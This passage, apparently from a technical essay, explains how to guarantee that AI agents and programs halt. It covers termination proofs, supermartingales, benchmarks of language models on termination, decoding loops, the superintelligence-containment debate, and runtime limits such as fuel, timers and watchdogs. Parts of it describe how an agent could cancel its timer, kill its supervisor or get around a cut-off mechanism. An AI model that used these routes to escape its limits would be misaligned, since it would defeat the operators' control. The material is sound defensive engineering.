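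TERMINATOR, a tool that Podelski and Rybalchenko developed with Byron Cook at Microsoft Research, used this idea to analyse Windows device drivers. It starts with an empty argument and searches for a path through the program that the argument doesn't cover. If it finds one, it looks for a quantity that falls along that path, adds it to the argument and searches again. Once the argument covers every path, it proves that the program terminates. If the tool can't find a falling quantity, it reports the path as a possible endless loop for a programmer to inspect. Because the halting problem is undecidable, any such tool will fail on some programs. It may stop without an answer, report a loop that isn't endless or keep searching forever.

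### Languages in which every program finishes

A designer can instead use a programming language that accepts only programs that finish, which avoids having to analyse a completed program. In a *total* functional language, every function returns a result for every input. The compiler usually enforces this by requiring a function that calls itself to do so on a smaller piece of its input, such as a list with one item fewer. The input's size then acts as a ranking function. Coq's own language works this way, so the programs that Blanchard and colleagues used inside their proof all finish, even though the machines they analyse run forever.

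A language in which every program finishes cannot express every program that always finishes. Suppose we list all the language's functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, then define a new function that, given n, runs the nth function on n and adds one. The new function always finishes, but it differs from the nth function on input n, so it isn't on the list and the language can't express it. The practical loss is often small. A programmer who can't show why a loop ends can give it a counter that falls by one on every pass, and decide what the program should do when the counter reaches zero.

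Linux uses a similar approach for eBPF, a system for loading small programs, such as network filters, into the core of the operating system. An endless loop there could freeze the whole machine. Before Linux loads a program, the eBPF verifier follows the possible paths through it and rejects it unless it can establish that they all end. The verifier rejected every loop until 2019 but now accepts those whose limits it can determine. It also rejects some harmless programs because analyzing them may exceed its limit of a million instructions.

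A program that passes the verifier can still run for a long time. eBPF provides a standard function that repeats a piece of code up to about eight million times, and a program can nest these loops. Two nested loops allow about 70 trillion repetitions, which would take nearly 20 hours if each took a billionth of a second.

### Language models as termination checkers

Language models can also judge whether a program terminates, often correctly. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, a competition for software verification tools. About two thirds of the programs halt on every input, and the rest can run forever on at least one.

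A model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". An answer of "does not terminate" had to include a witness, a graph of states and steps describing an endless run. UAutomizer, one of the verification tools in the competition, checked the witness. A correct "terminates" earned two points, and a correct "does not terminate" earned one if the witness was valid and none otherwise. "Unknown" scored zero. A wrong "does not terminate" lost 16 points and a wrong "terminates" lost 32, because someone who trusts that answer may deploy a program with an endless loop.

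Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model and scored them in two ways. One method used a single answer picked at random. The other used ten answers and counted the result as "unknown" if they differed. The maximum score was 4,079.

| System | Single answer | Ten answers that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (verification tool) | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
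| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (verification tool) | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE (verification tool) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The two best models scored higher with ten answers than every tool except PROTON, the competition winner, but neither matched UAutomizer with a single answer. The comparison is rough, since the models ran on different hardware under different limits. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

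The models were much worse at proving their answers. When they correctly answered "does not terminate", GPT-5 gave a valid witness only 41.4 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 40.7 per cent. GPT-5's rejected witnesses had the right format but did not describe a real endless run. These figures may be slightly low, because the official competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers accepts it. The task was easier for short programs. On 40 short programs that can run forever, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid graph on 80 per cent of attempts. When Sultan and colleagues asked it for a formula describing exactly which inputs cause the endless run, it succeeded on 87 per cent of attempts.

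The other half of the test matters more for a guarantee of stopping, but it did not require the models to prove anything. A model that answered "terminates" earned its two points without giving a ranking function or any other argument. Ten matching answers are not a proof either, since all ten can contain the same mistake. PROTON's answers have a similar weakness, because it sometimes falls back on what Sultan and colleagues describe as high-confidence checks. GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops and recursion but failed on about 15 per cent of the multi-threaded programs, which run several processes at once and are closer to an agent with sub-agents.

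Sultan and colleagues recommend that practical systems combine language models with proof checkers. For the migration loop, a model might propose 4b + r − 3, and an ordinary solver could confirm that every branch of the loop lowers it. A bad proposal would fail the check, so the engineer wouldn't need to trust the model.

### Does halting make alignment decidable?

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that termination would bring a much larger benefit. They assume that designers already have a judge, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. They call a system aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether it is aligned.

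Melo and colleagues then consider an ordinary neural network, which always finishes. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a verifier can run the network on each one and ask the judge about the result, so alignment is decidable. An agent that runs the network in a loop is not guaranteed to finish, so they propose restoring the guarantee with a global step counter or a mechanism inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state. They conclude that making halting decidable also makes other non-trivial properties decidable, including alignment.

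The argument about the neural network is correct, but termination alone does not support the general conclusion. For any program T, one can write a second program that takes a whole number n, runs T for up to n steps, and outputs "delete the database" if T has halted by then and "OK" if it has not. This second program finishes on every input, but some input makes it output the harmful command if and only if T halts. An algorithm that could tell, for every program that always finishes, whether any input produces a harmful output would therefore solve the halting problem. The Goldbach search can take the same form. A program that checks whether a given even number is the sum of two primes always finishes, but nobody knows whether it outputs "yes" for every even number above 2.

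If a program always finishes, some questions about it become decidable, because one can find out what it does on a particular input by running it. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, notes that Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computable using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start. For example, "outputs zero on input 5" is a non-trivial property of these functions that anyone can check. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, characterises exactly which properties are decidable for such classes of functions that always finish. Questions about infinitely many inputs are generally still undecidable.

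Limiting both the inputs and the running time makes every question of this kind decidable in principle, because there are only finitely many cases to check. The neural network met this condition. In practice, there are usually far too many cases to check. A 100-character message, at eight bits per character, has 2^800 possible forms, a number with 241 digits. For an agent, the input also includes every reply from its tools. If each of the 400 calls in the migration can return 1,000 characters, there are about 2^3,200,000 possible sequences of full-length replies.

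Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the check may be intractable and that decidability does not make a system aligned. They suggest aiming for something like 2⁸⁰ possibilities rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2⁸⁰ checks would take about 38 million years at a billion per second. The proof that the migration makes at most 400 calls does not need to check each possible reply, because the loop has the same structure whatever the database returns.

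Their more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. This requires no search through possible inputs, but the judge must always finish. Nearly all the difficulty is then in writing the judge, which they call the main obstacle. For an agent, a judge that checks one output at a time may also accept individually harmless steps that cause harm in combination.

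The paper also defines halting more weakly than a company might expect. Its "final state" can be a small set of states that the system keeps looping through and can never leave, so a model that outputs the word "Wait" forever would count as halted. Such a system is easier to analyse, but it is still running and using resources. Melo and colleagues also suggest a reward with a time penalty that eventually outweighs anything the system could gain by continuing. This gives the system a reason to stop only if it pursues the reward, while a step counter in the harness works whether or not it does.

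### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) reach the opposite conclusion in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, the best-known use of the halting problem against AI safety. They argue that no procedure can reliably prevent a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, from harming people. They define containment as requiring a procedure that blocks the machine's program whenever it would harm humans and otherwise lets it run.

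The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program will harm humans on a given input. Take an arbitrary program T that cannot harm anyone by itself, and write a new program that first runs T and then carries out a harmful action. The new program does harm exactly when T halts. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program.

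As with the halting problem, the theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. A developer needs a proof only about the system it intends to run, and can design that system to make the proof easier.

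Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires. A gate could spend up to an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, and block the program if it doesn't find one. This gate always finishes, and if its proofs are sound and its definition of harm is right, it never lets a harmful program through. It fails their definition only because it also blocks some harmless programs. They write that in practice one must accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but the gate can make all of its errors by blocking harmless programs. The theorem does not show how many useful programs such a gate would block, and that number could be very large.

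Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that designers could restrict the programs. They note that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, but argue that such restrictions are useless for a superintelligence, because it would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. This seems unavoidable if it is to help with problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that a system can surpass humans at the tasks they face without running arbitrary programs. That is plausible in principle, but it fits many present-day agents poorly, since they routinely write and run new code. A designer can still limit how long each piece of code runs. Whether that code does harm within a fixed number of steps is then no longer a halting problem, although predicting its effects on the outside world may remain extremely difficult.

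Fox objects that Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem too widely. In a separate argument that nobody may be able to recognise a superintelligence, they say the theorem covers any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. It covers only non-trivial properties of the function that the machine computes, and Fox argues that traits such as being intelligent or contained need not be properties of that function. This objection weakens their claim about recognising intelligence more than their argument about harm, which uses the halting problem directly.

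*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, also uses busy beavers, the machines that do the most before halting, to illustrate how hard containment would be. A 2016 preprint of the paper pointed out that about 40 five-state machines still lacked a proof that they run forever. Blanchard and colleagues have since supplied the missing proofs, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

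Similar arguments still appear in papers such as *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. The halting problem shows that no method can predict every behaviour of every program, but some behaviours of a very powerful program may still be easy to predict. If the harness makes at most 400 calls and abandons each one after 30 seconds, its loop ends even if the model can simulate any program.

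## Finishing when behaviour is random or learned

The migration loop ends on every run because the harness allows only three retries per batch. Suppose the engineer removes that limit, so the agent repeats each call until it succeeds, and each attempt's outcome is random. The loop no longer has a ranking function, because the first batch could fail forever. The engineer can still try to prove that endless runs have probability zero, or that most runs end soon.

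### Probability 1, average time and deadlines

A random process terminates *almost surely* if it finishes with probability 1. A finite expected running time, meaning the average over all possible runs, is a stronger guarantee. An engineer who needs a deadline has to prove that the system halts within T seconds with probability at least p, which can be written as a formula in probabilistic temporal logic.

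A process can finish with probability 1 and still have an infinite expected running time. In a symmetric random walk, for example, a point on a line moves one step left or right with equal probability. It returns to its starting place with probability 1, but the expected time to return is infinite.

An agent can behave in the same way. Suppose one record in the new database is faulty, and each repair either fixes a faulty record or breaks a sound one, with equal probability. The agent finishes when no faulty records are left. The probability that it is still working after 2n repairs is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n, divided by 4ⁿ, which is roughly 1/√(πn). That is about 8 per cent after 100 repairs, 0.8 per cent after 10,000 and 0.08 per cent after a million. This probability approaches zero as the number of repairs grows, so the agent finishes with probability 1.

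The expected number of repairs is the sum of the probabilities that the agent is still working after 0, 1, 2, 3 repairs and so on. These probabilities shrink so slowly that the sum is infinite. If the company cuts every run off at 10,000 repairs, the average run takes about 160. With a cutoff of a million, the average is about 1,600. For 99.9 per cent of runs to finish in time, the deadline would have to allow about 637,000 repairs.

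A finite expected running time implies termination with probability 1. It also gives a rough deadline, because at most one run in ten can take ten times the expected time or longer. Meeting a deadline with high probability implies neither a finite expected time nor termination with probability 1. An agent that loops forever in one run out of 1,000 and finishes quickly in the rest meets a short deadline 99.9 per cent of the time, but its expected running time is infinite.

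### Ranking supermartingales

Suppose each attempt in the loop with unlimited retries succeeds with probability at least 0.2, whatever happened before. Each call then reduces the number of batches left by at least 0.2 on average, which is enough to prove that the loop finishes with probability 1.

A ranking supermartingale is a quantity V that never goes below zero and falls by at least a fixed amount ε on average at every step until the process halts. Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan introduced the concept in 2013 to prove that programs terminate almost surely, as *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) recounts. A process with a ranking supermartingale halts with probability 1, and its expected number of steps is at most V(start)/ε (*Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus*, 2021). For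 the migration, V(start) is 100 batches and ε is 0.2, so it needs at most 100/0.2 = 500 calls on average.

To prove this, let T be the number of steps until the process halts, and suppose we watch until it halts or has made n steps. Each step lowers the expected value of V by at least ε, so when we stop watching, the expected value of V is at most V(start) − ε × E[steps made]. This expected value can't be negative, so the expected number of steps made is at most V(start)/ε. That limit is the same for every n, so it also applies to the expected value of T. A quantity with a finite average is finite with probability 1, so the process almost surely halts.

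Each condition on V is necessary:

- V needs a lower limit. A counter that starts at 100, falls by 3 on each pass and ends the loop only at exactly zero will go from 1 to −2 and then fall forever.
- The amount ε must be fixed. If V falls by smaller and smaller amounts, it may level off before the process halts.
- The average fall must hold in every state that the process can reach, given everything that has happened so far. If attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time across all batches but batch 41 always fails, V stops falling at batch 41 and the loop never ends.

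The random walk has no ranking supermartingale, because its expected time to finish is infinite and a ranking supermartingale would make it finite. *New Approaches for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) gives another kind of proof that can handle it. The proof uses a quantity that must not rise on average but need not fall, as long as it keeps moving and its steps are limited in size. The process then ends with probability 1, and the chance that it is still running after k steps is at most a constant multiple of 1/√k, which is the rate for the random walk.

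An expected time of 500 calls is a weak basis for a deadline, because by itself it guarantees only that at most half of all runs take 1,000 calls or more. If the change in V per step is also limited, the probability of a long run falls exponentially. In the migration, V changes by at most 1 per step, and a standard inequality shows that fewer than one run in 100 million needs more than 1,000 calls.

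A termination proof for a larger program may need several quantities at once, like the pair (batches left, retries left) in the earlier proof. *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný, 2017) extends that method to programs with random behaviour, so an engineer can build a proof from separate parts. For programs that use only linear arithmetic, a tool can find such proofs efficiently.

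### Certificates for neural controllers

The same method can prove that a machine controlled by a neural network reaches a chosen state. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) considered systems that must reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one. For a stopping requirement, the target could be the states in which a robot arm is at rest away from people. Random disturbances affect every step, so the guarantee is that the system succeeds with probability at least p.

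Their certificate, a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, is a function V of the system's state that meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state. For p = 0.9, this is 10.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), it falls by at least a fixed ε on average in the next step.

Take p = 0.9. If a non-negative quantity starts at 1 or below and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. Because V steadily falls on average, the system also cannot stay outside the target forever with V below 10. So with probability at least 0.9, the system reaches the target before V reaches 10, and therefore without entering the unsafe region.

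This guarantee has no deadline, and it doesn't require the system to stay in the target after reaching it. A robot arm could come to rest and then start moving again, like the agent that restarted in trace B.

A second neural network can learn V, so nobody has to find it by hand. Žikelić and colleagues first train the controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the target and penalising it for entering the unsafe region. They then train a network for V and check whether it meets the conditions. They can't test infinitely many states one by one, so they place a grid over the state space and test a stricter condition at the grid points. At each point, V must fall by more than a margin that depends on the grid spacing and on how steeply the two networks and the system's behaviour can change. If every grid point passes, the original condition also holds between the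 points.

When the check fails, the program adds the failing states to the training data, retrains both networks and repeats the check on a finer grid. The loop ends when a certificate passes. If none passes within three hours, the program stops and returns "unknown". Users don't have to trust the learned network, because the check covers every state.

Žikelić and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks: a simple system with two variables, a pendulum the controller must balance upright, and an agent that must steer past two obstacles. They proved success probabilities of at least 93.3, 92.1 and 90.4 per cent. An earlier method, which proved only that the system reaches the target and added safety bounds afterwards, gave 83.4 and 47.9 per cent on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

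They also started from controllers with a fifth of the usual initial training. With the controller held fixed, the program found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the controller, it proved 96.7 per cent for the simple system and 80.9 per cent for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. Training a system together with its proof may therefore be easier than verifying it afterwards, though either approach can fail if the initial controller is poor.

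All three tasks have only two state variables. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten, so a faster computer alone would not let the check handle many more variables. Each network has two hidden layers of 128 units, or about 17,000 parameters, while a language model with 7 billion parameters is about 400,000 times larger. The method also needs a formula for how the system responds to each action, and the probabilities of the disturbances. Nobody has such a formula for a database administered by another company, let alone for everything a language model might read. For an agent, proving something about the loop around the model is more practical, as in the migration example, where V was the number of batches left.

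### When generated text ends

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, including the end token, which finishes the text. Whether the text is certain to end depends on these probabilities and on how the software uses them to pick a token.

Suppose the end token has a probability of at least ξ at every position, whatever the text so far. Let V be 1 while the text continues and 0 once it has ended. Until the text ends, each token lowers V by at least ξ on average, so the text ends with probability 1 and its expected length is at most 1/ξ tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) showed in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that such a ξ exists whenever the values in the model's internal state are bounded, which common designs ensure. But ξ may be tiny. If it is one in a million, the result guarantees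 only that the expected length is at most a million tokens.

The end token's probability may also shrink as the text gets longer. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states that the text still ends with probability 1 if the end token's probability at position n is at least f(n), where f depends only on the position and the sum f(1) + f(2) + f(3) + … is infinite. If the probability is exactly 1/(n + 1), the chance that the text continues beyond N tokens is 1/(N + 1), so the text ends with probability 1, although its expected length is infinite. If the probability is 1/(n + 1)², the sum is finite and half of all texts never end, even though each could have ended at any position.

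Researchers call a language model *tight* if it gives endless texts a total probability of zero. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that many popular families of language models are tight. The proofs cover only the model's own probabilities, which software often changes when it generates text.

*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. *Top-k sampling* picks at random among the k most probable tokens, and *nucleus sampling* among the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. *Beam search* keeps several promising partial texts and extends each one. All these methods ignore unlikely tokens, which usually improves the text but may exclude the end token. If the end token has a probability of one in 1,000 at every position, a text sampled from the full distribution has 1,000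 tokens on average. Greedy decoding of the same model never ends if some other token is always more probable.

Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen with all four methods. They built a small network that always ranks the end token last. Its text is certain to end when the software samples from all the tokens, but a decoding method that excludes even the least likely token produces endless text with probability 1.

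They also measured how often trained models fail to end a text. Nobody can observe an endless text, so they counted texts that reached a length limit. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training text, greedy decoding reached the limit 12.35 per cent of the time for a simple recurrent network and 1.53 per cent for a more advanced one. When they sampled from all the probabilities instead, every text ended. They also trained GPT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters, further on Wikipedia passages. Under greedy decoding, it reached a limit of 500 tokens on 37.91 per cent of prompts.

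One remedy is to keep the end token available at every step of top-k or nucleus sampling. This makes endless text impossible in theory, although a few texts still reached the length limit. The other remedy changes the model so that the end token's probability rises with every step until even greedy decoding picks it. Every GPT-2 text then ended within 500 tokens, but the model became worse at predicting text.

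### Repetition loops and token limits

Models newer than GPT-2 still get stuck. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes repeat the same passage over and over. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive pieces of text appeared at least 20 times.

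At low *temperature*, a setting at which the software nearly always picks the most probable token, every reasoning model in the study looped. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped 76 per cent of the time, and a related model with 32 billion looped 37 per cent of the time. A small model that had learned from a larger one's answers looped in 30 per cent of its responses, compared with 4 per cent for the larger model. The same small model looped on 51 per cent of its attempts at hard problems and 13 per cent of those at easy ones.

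Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with a calculation. Suppose that in the training examples the next useful step follows 70 per cent of the time, and a restatement of something already known follows 30 per cent of the time. If the model can't distinguish the useful step from four other possible steps, it learns to give each of the five a probability of 14 per cent. The restatement still has 30 per cent, so greedy decoding chooses it, and often chooses it again at the next step. Each repetition also raises the probability the model gives to continuing the same text.

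A higher temperature removes most of the loops, but the small models' answers remain longer than their teacher's because the added randomness does not correct what they failed to learn. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed ones, and finds that a model's reasoning becomes circular before it starts repeating the same words. The paper proposes using the model's internal state to predict such loops early.

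A harness can guarantee that every text ends by setting a token limit, and the number of tokens left is then an ordinary ranking function. This doesn't help the model finish its work, though. A response that loops until it reaches a limit of 30,000 tokens may contain no answer, or only half of a tool call. The harness should therefore record whether the text ended with the end token or at the limit. To judge whether the limit is high enough, an engineer needs to know the probability that the model completes its answer within it. Raising the limit helps a model that is still making progress, but a model that is repeating itself will mostly continue to do so.

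### The 4/δ theorem

Systems that combine a language model with a verifier contain another loop of this kind. The model proposes a program or proof, the verifier checks it, and the model tries again if the check fails. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as four stages in a row. The model writes the code, a compiler accepts it, the system finds the loop invariants that the proof needs, and a solver proves that the code is correct. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the system tries the same stage again.

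Their theorem is that, for any fixed δ above zero, the system finishes with probability 1 and takes 4/δ attempts on average. The number of stages left is a ranking supermartingale that starts at 4 and falls by δ on average with each attempt, so the general bound gives the same figure.

With δ = 0.2, the mean of 4/δ is 20 attempts. About 41 per cent of runs take more than 20 attempts and about 2.8 per cent take more than 40, so 4/δ is not the hard limit that Dantas and colleagues describe. The second figure is the probability of at most three successes in 40 attempts.

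They also give a formula for long runs, in which the probability of needing more than k attempts is at most α(1 − δ)ᵏ for a constant α. With α as their proof defines it, this is at most 0.27 per cent for 40 attempts, about a tenth of the true value. A larger constant would not fix the formula, because a run can divide its failures among the four stages in many ways, which makes the true probability exceed (1 − δ)ᵏ by a factor that grows roughly with the cube of k. For only one run in 1,000 to exceed a limit, the limit has to be 61 attempts. The formula gives 45, which 1.3 per cent of runs would exceed.

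The theorem's average is correct, and 90,000 simulated runs agree with it. For δ = 0.2, the simulated mean was 19.9. But the simulations drew random numbers from the distribution the theorem assumes, so they check the arithmetic and provide no evidence about language models. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

Real systems may not satisfy the assumptions. If the model writes code that compiles but contains a bug, repeating the solver stage can't succeed, and the system has to go back and change the code. If two requirements in the specification contradict each other, no program can meet it, and a sound verifier will reject every attempt. The table shows how the figures change when δ is 0.2 but other assumptions differ.

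| Situation | Mean attempts | Still running after 40 | Still running after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 20 | 2.8% | practically none |
| Every failure sends the system back to stage one | 780 | 95% | 28% |
| One task in 20 is impossible | infinite | 7.7% | 5% |
| The task is impossible | infinite | 100% | 100% |

The theorem requires a positive chance of success on the particular problem being attempted, which an average success rate does not establish. Dantas and colleagues list published rates from 0.36 to 0.88 as typical values of δ, but these are averages over sets of problems. A model that solves 36 per cent of problems on the first attempt may have a 36 per cent chance on each, or it may always solve some and never solve the others.

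The chance of success must also stay the same from one attempt to the next. In one of the loops that Pipis and colleagues examined, a model reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. If that chance falls with each failure, as the end token's probability did in the example with 1/(n + 1)², the system may never finish even though every attempt could succeed. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift. They suggest measuring the recent success rate and, if it drops below 0.3, clearing the model's context or raising its temperature. These changes may help a model that is stuck, but not if the task is impossible.

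Repeated failure is evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose that one task in 20 is impossible at the first stage, and that the rest have a success chance of 0.2 per attempt. After 20 failures, the probability that the task is impossible has risen from 5 per cent to about 82 per cent, so it makes sense to give up at some point. In the migration, a limit of 31 attempts per batch would give each batch with a success chance of 0.2 per attempt about a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding. The whole job would take at most 3,100 calls, and the harness would log batch 41, which has a duplicate customer number, as failed.

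## Enforcing a time limit while the system runs

An engineer can also limit an agent without analysing it, by using a mechanism that counts something, such as instructions or seconds, and stops the agent at a limit. The engineer then doesn't have to prove anything about the language model or a script it has just written. They still have to show that the count is right, that the agent can't reset it and that the cut-off works, but these are properties of a small piece of software or hardware.

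### Counting instructions

The Ethereum blockchain runs the same small programs on thousands of computers, so an endless loop in one program could hang the whole network. Ethereum therefore charges for each instruction in units called gas. Adding two numbers costs 3 units, and permanently storing a new value costs thousands. The user who starts a program sets a limit on how much gas it can use. If the gas runs out, every computer stops the program at the same instruction and undoes its changes, but the user still pays for the gas.

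The remaining gas is a whole number that falls as the program runs, so it serves as a ranking function even for a program that nobody can analyse. The program can't add to its own gas, and any program it calls draws on the same supply. A budget for sub-agents should work the same way. The limit applies only to one run, because the sender can start the program again with more gas. Users have to trust that most of the computers in the network apply the rules.

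WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that can run on almost any machine, and Wasmtime is software that runs programs in this format. In the migration, the agent might write a script that converts old customer records to the new format, and the harness could run it in Wasmtime with a limited amount of *fuel*. Wasmtime's *Enum Timeout* defines this amount as the total the program may consume. Fuel counts instructions, and a script run again with the same fuel and inputs always stops at the same point.

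Wasmtime can also count time. A separate thread advances a global counter, called the epoch, and the running program keeps checking it. The proposal for this mechanism, *Add epoch-based interruption* (cfallin, 2022), explained that the compiler inserts a check at the start of each function and wherever a loop jumps back. These checks catch any endless computation, because a stretch of code with no loops or function calls soon ends. According to Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, the checks slow the program by around 10 per cent, less than fuel does.

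Epochs were proposed as a replacement for fuel, but Wasmtime still offers both. An epoch may interrupt the same script at different points on different runs, or the script may finish in time. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* therefore recommends fuel when runs must be repeatable.

When a program reaches the limit, Wasmtime can either end it or pause it and let the host, here the harness, decide whether to resume it. Only the first option is a hard limit, because a harness could keep resuming a paused program forever.

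The script can't change either counter, because WebAssembly gives it access only to its own memory. The engineer has to trust the harness that sets the limit and the compiler that inserts the checks. Neither counter limits the time the script spends waiting for the database, because the script executes no instructions while it waits, so it uses no fuel and reaches no epoch check. The harness's 30-second limit on each call is still necessary for this reason.

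### Timers and watchdogs

An operating system can end a running program written in any language. A hardware timer interrupts the program many times a second and returns control to the operating system, which can then end the program instead of resuming it. For the migration, a small supervisor program could start the harness and have the operating system kill the harness at six o'clock. Time spent waiting for the database counts towards this limit.

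A harness that sets its own timer can also cancel it. So can the agent, if it can edit the harness's memory or run commands under the same user account. The supervisor should therefore run under an account that the agent can't use. On Linux, a process can ignore an ordinary request to exit but not the kill signal. Killing the harness doesn't kill the processes it has started, so the supervisor has to keep them in one group and kill the whole group. Killing the group doesn't stop a sub-agent on a rented server or a request that the database has already accepted. The arrangement also fails if the agent gets administrator rights, because it can then stop the supervisor or change the clock.

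A watchdog is a hardware countdown timer, either built into the computer's chip or in a separate device. If it reaches zero, it resets the computer or cuts the power, even if the operating system has crashed. Engineers use watchdogs in equipment that is hard to restart by hand, such as space probes.

In normal use, the software restarts the countdown every second or so to show that it is still working. This catches a frozen harness but not an agent that keeps retrying batch 41, because the harness is still running and keeps restarting the countdown. To enforce a deadline, the engineer has to prevent the harness from restarting it. For example, a relay with its own clock and no data connection to the server could cut the power at six. The company then has to trust the relay, its clock and everyone with a key to the cabinet.

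### What a cut-off can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which requirements a mechanism can enforce if it watches a system's steps and terminates the system when the next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism knows only what has happened so far in the current run. Schneider derived three conditions from this:

- The requirement must judge each run separately, because the mechanism has no information about other possible runs.
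- Once the beginning of a run is unacceptable, every continuation must be unacceptable too. The mechanism can't let a bad beginning through in the hope of a later repair, because the run may end before the repair.
- Every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after finitely many steps, since otherwise the mechanism never has a reason to act.

Any requirement that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a mechanism that can only cut off a system can't enforce anything else exactly. It can't enforce a liveness property such as eventual halting, because a system that hasn't halted yet might still halt later.

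A mechanism can still make every run end by enforcing a stricter rule. If it cuts the agent off after 400 calls, every run halts, including those that would have halted on their own after 401. Schneider notes that a mechanism for a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but may forbid acceptable runs. He also shows that mechanisms combine easily, so if one limits instructions and another limits seconds, the system obeys both.

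Some safety properties are also impossible to enforce. Schneider's example is a rule against making anyone wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The passage of time breaks this rule, and no mechanism can prevent that. If the rule counts the system's execution steps instead of seconds, a mechanism can enforce it by stopping the system before it exceeds the limit.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) turned this observation into an exact condition. They divided events into those that a mechanism can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A mechanism can enforce a safety property only if every violation occurs at an event that it can prevent. It must also be possible to compute whether the run so far is acceptable, and a run with no events yet must be acceptable.

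A mechanism can enforce a rule that forbids a login for at least three clock ticks after a failure, because it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed. It can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three ticks of a request. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the fourth breaks the rule, and the mechanism can't block that tick.

"Halted by six o'clock" can be written as the first rule, with the agent performing no action after six. Any violation is then an action, such as a tool call or message, that the mechanism can block, so the deadline is enforceable whatever the agent tries to do.

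"Migration completed by six o'clock" has the form of the second rule. Suppose the agent has copied 97 of 100 batches by 5:59 p.m. and does nothing for the next minute. At six the requirement has failed, although the mechanism had no action to block. Cutting the agent off earlier only ensures that the last three batches stay uncopied. Schneider gives a similar example from online shopping. A mechanism can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing.

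If *halted* also means that no database is still working on a request, refusing new actions at six is too late, because a call that began at 5:59:50 could continue until 6:00:20. If the database always stops working on a call within 30 seconds, the mechanism can meet this requirement by refusing new calls after 5:59:30. If the database can keep working on a request after the harness has stopped waiting for it, the mechanism needs a way to cancel the request in the database.

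The mechanism must also intercept every way the agent can act. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside it, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. For the migration, the ways to act include scheduled jobs and commands that a script runs without going through the harness. The agent must also be unable to change the mechanism's rules or its record of what has happened.

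### Holding actions back

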